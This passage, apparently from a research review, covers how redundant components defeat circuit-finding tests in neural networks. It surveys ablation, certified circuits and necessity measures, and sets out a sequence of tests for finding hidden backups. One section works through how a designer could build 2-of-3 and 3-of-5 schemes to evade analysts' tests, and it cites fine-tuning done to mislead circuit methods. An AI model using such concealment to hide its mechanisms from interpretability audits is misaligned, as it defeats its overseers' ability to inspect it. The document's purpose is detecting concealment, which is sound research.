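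The result still depends on how long the optimiser runs. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.84 after 80 and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues want the decomposition to be more robust, but they don't know how much robustness is necessary. A claim that a circuit survives worst-case ablation therefore means little without the number of steps and the restrictions on the masks.

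Even a perfect optimiser would not find an omitted duplicate. Suppose y = max(a, b), where a and b both equal 1, and a has importance 1 while b has importance 0. The mask on a is fixed at 1, and the mask on b can take any value m between 0 and 1, so the output is max(1, m), which is always 1. The optimiser would also miss an omitted standby for a, because the standby acts only when a is suppressed, and the mask on a stays at 1.

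Training also penalises importance, which favours marking only one of two duplicates as important. The other is still in the decomposition, because the pieces and the remainder must add up to the original weights. It may count as important on other inputs, but an explanation of this input would leave it out. Finding it requires removing a as well and comparing the circuit with the full model, as in a completeness test. Worst-case masks can find outside parts that can disturb a circuit, while completeness tests can also find outside parts that can replace it.

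### Circuits that change from one search to the next

If a and b are duplicates, one search may return a and another b, and both circuits will be faithful. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in five Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a token from an earlier occurrence of a sequence. The researchers varied how common the tokens were in the training data and ran the greedy search ACDC several times for each frequency range, which gave 75 circuits.

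The circuits' connections differed between frequency ranges and between repeated runs on the same range. But connections found for only one range generally helped on the others too. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that the search must select among redundant connections, and that small differences in the data can change which ones it selects. This is plausible, but the strength of the shared core also suggests that many of the varying connections contributed little. Removing the core from the full model would help show whether those connections could take over.

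They also found that the evaluation method can make a circuit look much more faithful than it is. Some tests keep every outgoing connection of a selected component, including those the search rejected. This raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. A rejected backup connection could then help the circuit pass a test meant to exclude that connection.

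Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, deal with a related problem, that changing a few examples in a dataset can change the circuit that a search returns. Their method works with any search algorithm:

1. Delete each example from the dataset at random with probability p.
2. Run the search on the examples that remain.
3. Repeat this many times and record how often the search includes each component.
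4. Certify a component as in the circuit if its share of inclusions is above a threshold τ, and as out if its share of exclusions is above τ. Otherwise, make no decision.

Anani and colleagues guarantee, at a chosen level of statistical confidence, that a certified decision stays the same for any dataset that differs by at most R edits. An edit adds, removes or replaces one example, and:

R = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

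The formula follows from how often the random deletions remove the edited examples. They remove all R of them with probability p^R, and the search then receives the same data as it would without the edits. The edits can therefore change a component's share by at most 1 − p^R. A share that started above τ stays above one half if τ − (1 − p^R) is at least 0.5. For p = 0.9 and τ = 0.9, the largest such R is 4. This only ensures that the majority can't reverse. The share could still fall below τ, which would turn a decision into an abstention.

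The guarantee covers only stability, so a certified circuit can still be incomplete. For y = max(a, b), a search that removes one component at a time from the intact model would miss both components every time, and the method would certify that both are outside the circuit. If the search always tested b first and discarded it, the method would stably certify a circuit containing only a. If the search chose between them at random, each would appear about half the time and the method would leave both undecided. Undecided components are therefore worth testing together, although they may be unstable for other reasons.

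In GPT-2 small, certified circuits used up to 80% fewer connections than ordinary ones, with equal or better accuracy. This is useful if the aim is a compact circuit that can perform the task, but a smaller faithful circuit may also leave out more of the backups.

### Whether removing the circuit harms only its own task

A further test removes the whole circuit from the model and checks whether the behaviour disappears. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared this removal with that of a random set of the same size and mix of component types, drawn from outside the circuit:

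Necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

If the intact model scores 80%, and its score falls to 70% without the random set and to 30% without the circuit, then necessity is 0.5. This test can detect a duplicate that the claimed circuit omits. For example, if the claimed circuit for max(a, b) contains only a, removing a leaves the output unchanged, so necessity is zero.

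A circuit can have high necessity and still be incomplete. Suppose a component d feeds two duplicates, a and b, and the claimed circuit contains only d and a. Removing d and a from the model stops the behaviour because b depends on d. A completeness test that removes only a from both the circuit and the model would reveal the omission, since the circuit would fail while the model continued to work through b.

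Li and Subramani studied six tasks in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they ranked components with two gradient-based methods, and in their main analysis they kept the top 10% as that example's list. A task's circuit was the set of components that appeared in at least half of its lists. They built one set of circuits from attention heads and whole MLP layers, and another from individual MLP neurons. In the table, consistency is the median share of an example's list that belongs to the task's circuit. The specificity gap is how much more accuracy a task lost when they removed its own circuit than when they removed another task's, on average. Each cell gives the results of the two ranking methods.

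| Circuits made of | Consistency | Specificity gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 88.6% / 78.4% | 0.7 / 5.4 |
| Individual neurons | 3.9% / 4.5% | 29.4 / 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP layers had clearly positive necessity on five of the six tasks, but removing another task's circuit usually did nearly as much damage, largely because the circuits shared many components. In Llama-3.2-3B, one ranking method placed the same 17 components in all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP layers. A circuit can therefore have high necessity because it contains components that matter for almost everything the model does. The random set doesn't rule this out because it may contain less important MLP layers, so removing other tasks' circuits is a better control.

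Boolean logic was the exception among the six tasks, with circuits that were consistent but had low necessity. The components may have had backups outside the circuit, or the ranking may have selected components that mattered little. Li and Subramani's measurements don't distinguish these explanations. Comparing the circuit with the full model under the same partial removals could help, if the circuit can perform the task on its own.

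Redundancy might also contribute to the low consistency of the neuron circuits. If several neurons can do the same job, the ranking may select different ones on different examples, and few would appear in half of the lists. Li and Subramani did not test this explanation, and different examples may instead depend on different neurons.

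## Which tests a deliberately distributed mechanism would pass

Every test described so far misses at least one kind of redundancy. A designer who knew which tests an analyst would run could therefore spread a mechanism over several parts to pass more than one of them. Toy networks are the easiest place to find out how many tests such a mechanism could pass, because we know which parts implement it and can calculate every result by hand.

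### Four designs and five tests

Each design has an output y, which is 1 if the behaviour is present and 0 if it is absent:

- Duplicate pair: a and b are both 1, and y = max(a, b).
- Standby pair: a is 1 and b is 0. If a falls silent, b turns on and keeps y at 1.
- 2-of-3 scheme: three parts are all 1, and y is 1 if at least two of them are active.
- 3-of-5 scheme: five parts are all 1, and y is 1 if at least three of them are active.

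The last two are k-of-n schemes. In the restoration tests, the corrupted input sets every part to 0 and lacks the information that b needs to turn on. Freezing holds the other parts at their original values but lets the step that counts them respond. The table gives the size of the change in y.

| Design | Remove one | Restore one | Freeze the rest and remove one | Remove one, then another | Remove a large enough set |
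|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate pair, either part | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, then 1 | 1 (both parts) |
| Standby pair, starting with a | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0, then 1 | 1 (both parts) |
| Standby pair, starting with b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, then 1 | 1 (both parts) |
| 2-of-3 scheme, any part | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, then 1 | 1 (any two parts) |
| 3-of-5 scheme, any part | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, then 0 | 1 (any three parts) |

The rows for the two pairs follow from the earlier examples, where either part alone can keep y at 1, so y falls only after both are removed. The only new case is removing b while a is frozen, which has no effect because b was already inactive.

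In the 2-of-3 scheme, removing one part leaves two, so y stays at 1. Freezing the other two during the removal changes nothing, because they would have stayed at 1 anyway. A second removal leaves one part, and y falls to 0. Restoring only one part is not enough to bring y back to 1. In the 3-of-5 scheme, y stays at 1 after two removals, which leave three parts, and falls to 0 after the third. Restoring only one part leaves the count two short.

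An analyst who combined single removals with single restorations would find both duplicates and the primary component of the standby pair, but would find nothing in the 2-of-3 scheme and might conclude that all three of its parts are idle. Freezing wouldn't help either. The 3-of-5 scheme still works after any two parts are removed, so the search for backups that Gong and colleagues proposed would need two known parts of that scheme, compared with one of the 2-of-3 scheme.

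### How many parts it takes

An analyst must remove n − k + 1 parts together to disable the mechanism, or restore k parts together to recover it. These two numbers add up to n + 1, so for a fixed n, making one test harder makes the other easier. In a 4-of-5 scheme, for example, restoration takes four parts but removal takes only two.

Suppose a designer wants a scheme to give no result when an analyst removes or restores up to m parts. Surviving the removals requires n − k ≥ m, and staying silent under the restorations requires k ≥ m + 1. Adding the two conditions gives:

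n ≥ 2m + 1

The smallest such scheme is 2-of-3 for m = 1 and 3-of-5 for m = 2. Because the 3-of-5 scheme needs three components, restoring any pair also gives no result.

The interactions follow the same pattern. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the effect of removing a set equals the sum of the single-removal effects plus an interaction for every subset of two or more components. In the 2-of-3 scheme, each of the three pairs has an interaction of 1, and the interaction among all three parts is −2:

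Joint effect = 0 + 3 × 1 − 2 = 1

In the 3-of-5 scheme, every pair has an interaction of 0. The ten triples each contribute 1, the five sets of four contribute −3 each, and the full set contributes 6:

Joint effect = 0 + 0 + 10 × 1 − 5 × 3 + 6 = 1

Measuring the interaction between every pair of components in a network would give no evidence that the five parts of this scheme are related.

### Cut sets and path sets

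Engineers use such schemes to keep machines running when parts fail. In 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann studied how to build reliable systems from unreliable parts. One of his building blocks was a majority organ, whose output matches at least two of its three inputs.

A 2-of-3 majority vote still gives the right output if one part fails to fire or fires when it shouldn't. A duplicate pair tolerates only the first fault, because either part can trigger it alone. Removing one part causes the first fault and restoring one part causes the second, so a scheme built to tolerate both passes both tests.

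Fault-tree analysis, a method for working out how a system can fail, has terms for the sets an analyst needs to find. *Trust a Few* (2026), a paper on the assumptions protocols rely on, summarises them. A minimal cut set is a set of failures that together bring the system down, and a minimal path set is a set of components that together keep it working. Neither set has an unnecessary member.

Both pairs in the table have one minimal cut set, {a, b}, and two minimal path sets, {a} and {b}. In the 2-of-3 scheme, each of the three possible pairs is both a cut set and a path set, as is each of the ten possible triples in the 3-of-5 scheme. Removing one component at a time can find only one-member cut sets, and restoring one at a time can find only one-member path sets. Single restoration still misses the path set {b] when b is a standby, because b's original activation is 0.

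Every cut set must share a member with every path set, since otherwise the path set would survive the removal and keep the system working. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply this relation to neural networks. Their "blocking sets" are cut sets, and their faithful circuits are path sets. If adding components never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful, the smallest set that shares a member with every blocking set is a smallest faithful circuit. They use this in a search:

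1. Remove every component alone, then every pair, then every triple, and so on up to a chosen size, skipping sets that contain a known blocking set.
2. After each size, calculate the smallest set that shares a member with every blocking set found so far.
3. Test whether this set is a faithful circuit. If it is, stop.

In the 3-of-5 scheme, the search finds nothing among single components and pairs, then finds all ten triples. Any set that shares a member with every triple must contain at least three of the five components, so the search correctly returns three.

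Calculating the smallest overlapping set is hard in the worst case, but modern solvers often manage it. Testing all the combinations takes more computation. Hadad and colleagues stopped at sets of three in their experiments on image classifiers, whose circuits had at most a few dozen neurons or filters. That limit would be just enough for a 3-of-5 scheme, but a 4-of-7 scheme has no cut set smaller than four, so the search would end without finding any of its parts.

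### What the copies still give away

A designer can't hide every part of the mechanism at once. Copies that write the answer directly to the logit keep their direct effects. To hide those copies, the designer needs a later component that reads them and whose output levels off, like the vote in the toy schemes. But removing that component stops the behaviour, so it is a cut set with one member.

Von Neumann faced the same difficulty, because a majority organ can fail like any other part. Duplicating the vote doesn't fully solve the problem in a transformer. If three voting components each contribute a third of the answer's logit, removing one loses that third. A later component could make up the loss, but the last layer has nothing after it except the rescaling. A designer could divide the final contribution among a hundred components that write 0.02 logits each. Each might fall below an analyst's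 threshold, but their contributions add up, so removing ten at a time would lower the logit by 0.2 each time.

The parts also need information from earlier in the network. If one component supplies all of them, removing it stops the behaviour. Protecting every stage of a three-stage mechanism with its own 3-of-5 scheme takes 15 parts instead of 3, excluding the voting itself. Each extra part takes up capacity that the model could use for something else. Active parts can also be visible without ablation. For instance, several of the refusal directions that Coalson and Hong trained into Llama3-8B were clearly active on harmful prompts.

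A k-of-n scheme also fails if all its parts are removed, so there is always some set of parts whose removal disables it. A design with many parts makes that set harder to find.

### Where trained networks differ from the toys

Trained networks rarely switch between exactly 0 and 1. A more realistic 2-of-3 scheme would count its active parts, s, and pass the total through a smooth step:

y = 1 / (1 + e^(−4(s − 1.5)))

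With three, two, one and no active parts, y is about 0.998, 0.881, 0.119 and 0.002. Removing one part lowers y by 0.12, and restoring one part after removing all three raises it by the same amount. Removing two lowers it by 0.88, almost four times the sum of their separate effects. A cutoff of 0.2 for single-part effects would exclude all three parts, but ranking components by effect would place them above idle ones. Components with weak effects near the top of a ranking are therefore good candidates to remove together.

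The parts may also contribute unequally, like the six neurons that act after the word "an", so cut sets can differ in size.

*The Kinetics of Training* (2026) reports that the smallest cut set (a group whose joint ablation destroys a capability) had one or two members in small models and early in training, and three in large models and late in training. Late in training, ablating single heads often had too little effect to reveal a circuit, which the paper attributes to redundant copies. It recommends examining a capability shortly after it first appears.

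At that stage, many capabilities seem to need all their parts. In 32 of the paper's 120 cases, which covered seven capabilities, the capability was present and at least two parts were individually necessary. If the parts made equal, additive contributions, removing one of two would leave 50% of the capability, and removing one of six would leave 83%. Less than that remained in all 32 cases. These cases can't show how common redundancy is, because they were selected for having parts that mattered individually. Testing an early checkpoint also helps only if the redundancy developed later, and a designer could have built it in from the start.

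*Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports more direct evidence than Mueller could cite in 2024 that one prediction can have several sufficient causes. On half of the predictions where one of its procedures succeeded, the procedure found more than one set of components that could carry the answer alone. These sets may overlap, though, and any component they all share could still be individually necessary. One set might also be a backup that is inactive in the intact model. The search for sufficient sets returned a median of 16 or 18 components, depending on the replacement values. These are upper bounds on the size of the smallest sufficient set, which the search isn't guaranteed to find.

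Trained networks can also violate the assumption that adding components never breaks a working circuit. Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with components combined by XOR, which gives 1 when an odd number of inputs are 1. In their example, v1 carries the right answer, while v2 and v3 are equal and cancel each other. Removing any one component breaks the circuit, so all three look necessary. But removing v2 and v3 together leaves v1, which still gives the right answer.

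They also prove that the assumption holds under a stricter definition of faithfulness, which requires the circuit to match the model over a range of inputs and replacement values. The range must include every combination of the activations it allows. Checking this is slow even in small models. For a classifier of handwritten digits, guaranteeing faithfulness over only a range of inputs took about ten minutes per circuit, compared with 0.3 seconds for testing samples.

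### An order of tests

An analyst who suspects redundancy can start with tests that need few runs and move on to larger groups of heads only if the results justify it. The run counts below are for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, where one run is one pass over the chosen prompts.

| Test | Runs | Stop if | Go on if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove all candidates together | 1 | The behaviour survives, so the mechanism must lie in other components | The behaviour disappears |
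| 2. Remove each one alone and restore each one alone | 288 | The components that are individually necessary bring the behaviour back when restored together | They don't, or no component is individually necessary |
| 3. Freeze suspected backups and repeat the removals | 1 or 2 per suspect | A removal now stops the behaviour, and joint removal confirms the backup | The removals still have little effect |
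| 4. Remove heads one after another, then put them back one after another, each in two opposite orders | 576 | Further orders add no new components | New components keep appearing |
| 5. Remove the group found, and compare it with matched random groups and unrelated text | A few dozen | The damage is specific to the behaviour | Random groups do similar damage |

The first test matters because a search that finds nothing is weak evidence if the candidates never included the mechanism. For example, an analyst who ablates only attention heads can't find a mechanism that lies entirely in MLP neurons.

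In the second test, the search for backup circuits can stop once a group of components is shown to be sufficient for the task and each component in it is shown to be necessary. By definition, a path set is sufficient for the task, so it must contain every necessary component. No circuit can therefore perform the task without the whole group. This holds only if adding components never breaks a circuit, and only for the inputs and replacement values tested.

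Another useful test compares the sum of the single-removal effects with the effect of removing everything. In the toy designs, the sum is 0 and the joint effect is 1, a clear sign of redundancy. Agreement between the two is less informative. Suppose a network adds the output of a duplicate pair to that of two components that work in sequence. Removing one duplicate has no effect, and removing both has an effect of 1. Removing either or both of the sequential components has an effect of 1. The four single-removal effects add up to 2, which equals the effect of removing all four components, even though the network contains a duplicate.

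The fourth test can reveal every part of a k-of-n scheme without trying every combination. In a 3-of-5 scheme with parts a, b, c, d and e, the analyst removes each part in order, putting it back if the behaviour stops. This removes a and b and keeps c, d and e. Repeating the process in the opposite order removes e and d and keeps a, b and c. Each part is kept in at least one pass, so the two passes together identify all five.

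More generally, two passes that remove parts in opposite orders identify the first k and the last k parts, which covers the whole scheme if k is at least half of n. If k is smaller, the analyst can use the put-back procedure described earlier, which identifies the first and last n − k + 1 parts. Because k and n − k + 1 add up to n + 1, at least one of them is always more than half of n. Running both procedures takes four passes, or 576 runs in GPT-2 small, far fewer than testing every triple.

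This result depends on the toy assumptions. Unequal parts can stay hidden in both orders, and suppressing heads can make the outcome depend on which component comes first. Extra passes in random orders take only 144 runs each, so they are worth repeating until they find no new components. The fifth test is essential because the procedure always returns a group, even if removing that group merely damages the whole model.

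A completeness test that removes one part at a time from both the circuit and the model is a less computationally intensive way to judge a published circuit. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) uses it to look for equivalents that a circuit leaves out. For a 3-of-5 scheme, the test works if the claimed circuit has exactly three of the parts. If it has four, removing one leaves three, so both the circuit and the model keep working and the fifth part stays hidden, so the analyst should first remove any spare parts from the circuit.

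A search can reasonably end when removing a group nearly eliminates the behaviour and controls rule out general damage. Punzo and colleagues met the first condition by deleting just 20 connections, which formed a cut set, though not necessarily a minimal one.

### Models built with redundancy and benchmarks without it

Searches of preprints in October 2026 found no model built with redundancy to mislead circuit analysis. The searches did not cover forums, blogs or unpublished work, so such a model may exist. The known examples of deliberate redundancy have other aims. Coalson and Hong wanted refusal to survive attacks, and *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* includes a toy model with redundant mechanisms to test whether its method can detect them. The method missed many of the redundant attention parts. In the same check on circuits from trained models, one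 circuit seemed complete and another showed preliminary signs of missing redundant mechanisms, but the check covered only a small fraction of the parts.

In the closest case of deliberate deception, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2024), in *From Feature Visualization to Visual Circuits*, fine-tuned the image classifiers AlexNet and ResNet-50 to mislead a method that builds circuits from the weights it ranks as most important. In AlexNet, accuracy stayed about the same but the new rankings were only weakly correlated with the old ones, so someone comparing the circuits before and after would have described two different mechanisms.

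This doesn't show that a distributed mechanism can defeat ablation, because the method that Nanfack and colleagues attacked ranks weights by a gradient-based score on the intact model and never removes suspected backups together. The new circuits also reproduced the original activity about as well as the old ones had, so the fine-tuning may have partly moved the mechanism instead of only disguising it. This is hard to tell because the circuits they displayed kept about 60% of the weights and could have included much of the old mechanism. The attack was less successful when they targeted several circuits at once while preserving accuracy, which fits the idea that concealing circuits makes a model less accurate.

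Standard benchmarks don't fill this gap. Many use Tracr models, and Vaidyanathan and colleagues found practically no interaction between any component and the rest of the model in 99 of the 129 they examined. In the other 30, the interaction was zero in nearly half of the cases where patching a component changed the output.

Tracr stores each program variable in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so changing one component affects only the operations that use its output. An interaction can arise only if one of those operations also reads something else that differs between the two inputs, for example when it compares two counts. Otherwise the effects add up.

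A lack of interaction doesn't rule out redundancy, as the 2-of-3 scheme showed, but there is no obvious reason for a model to contain spare copies if it was compiled from a program that calculates each variable once. A high score on a benchmark of such models is therefore weak evidence that a method can find spare copies. Mueller has called for shared toy models with duplicates and standby components built in. Adding 2-of-3 and 3-of-5 schemes would make the benchmark harder, because a method that tests components only one or two at a time would fail on at least one of them.
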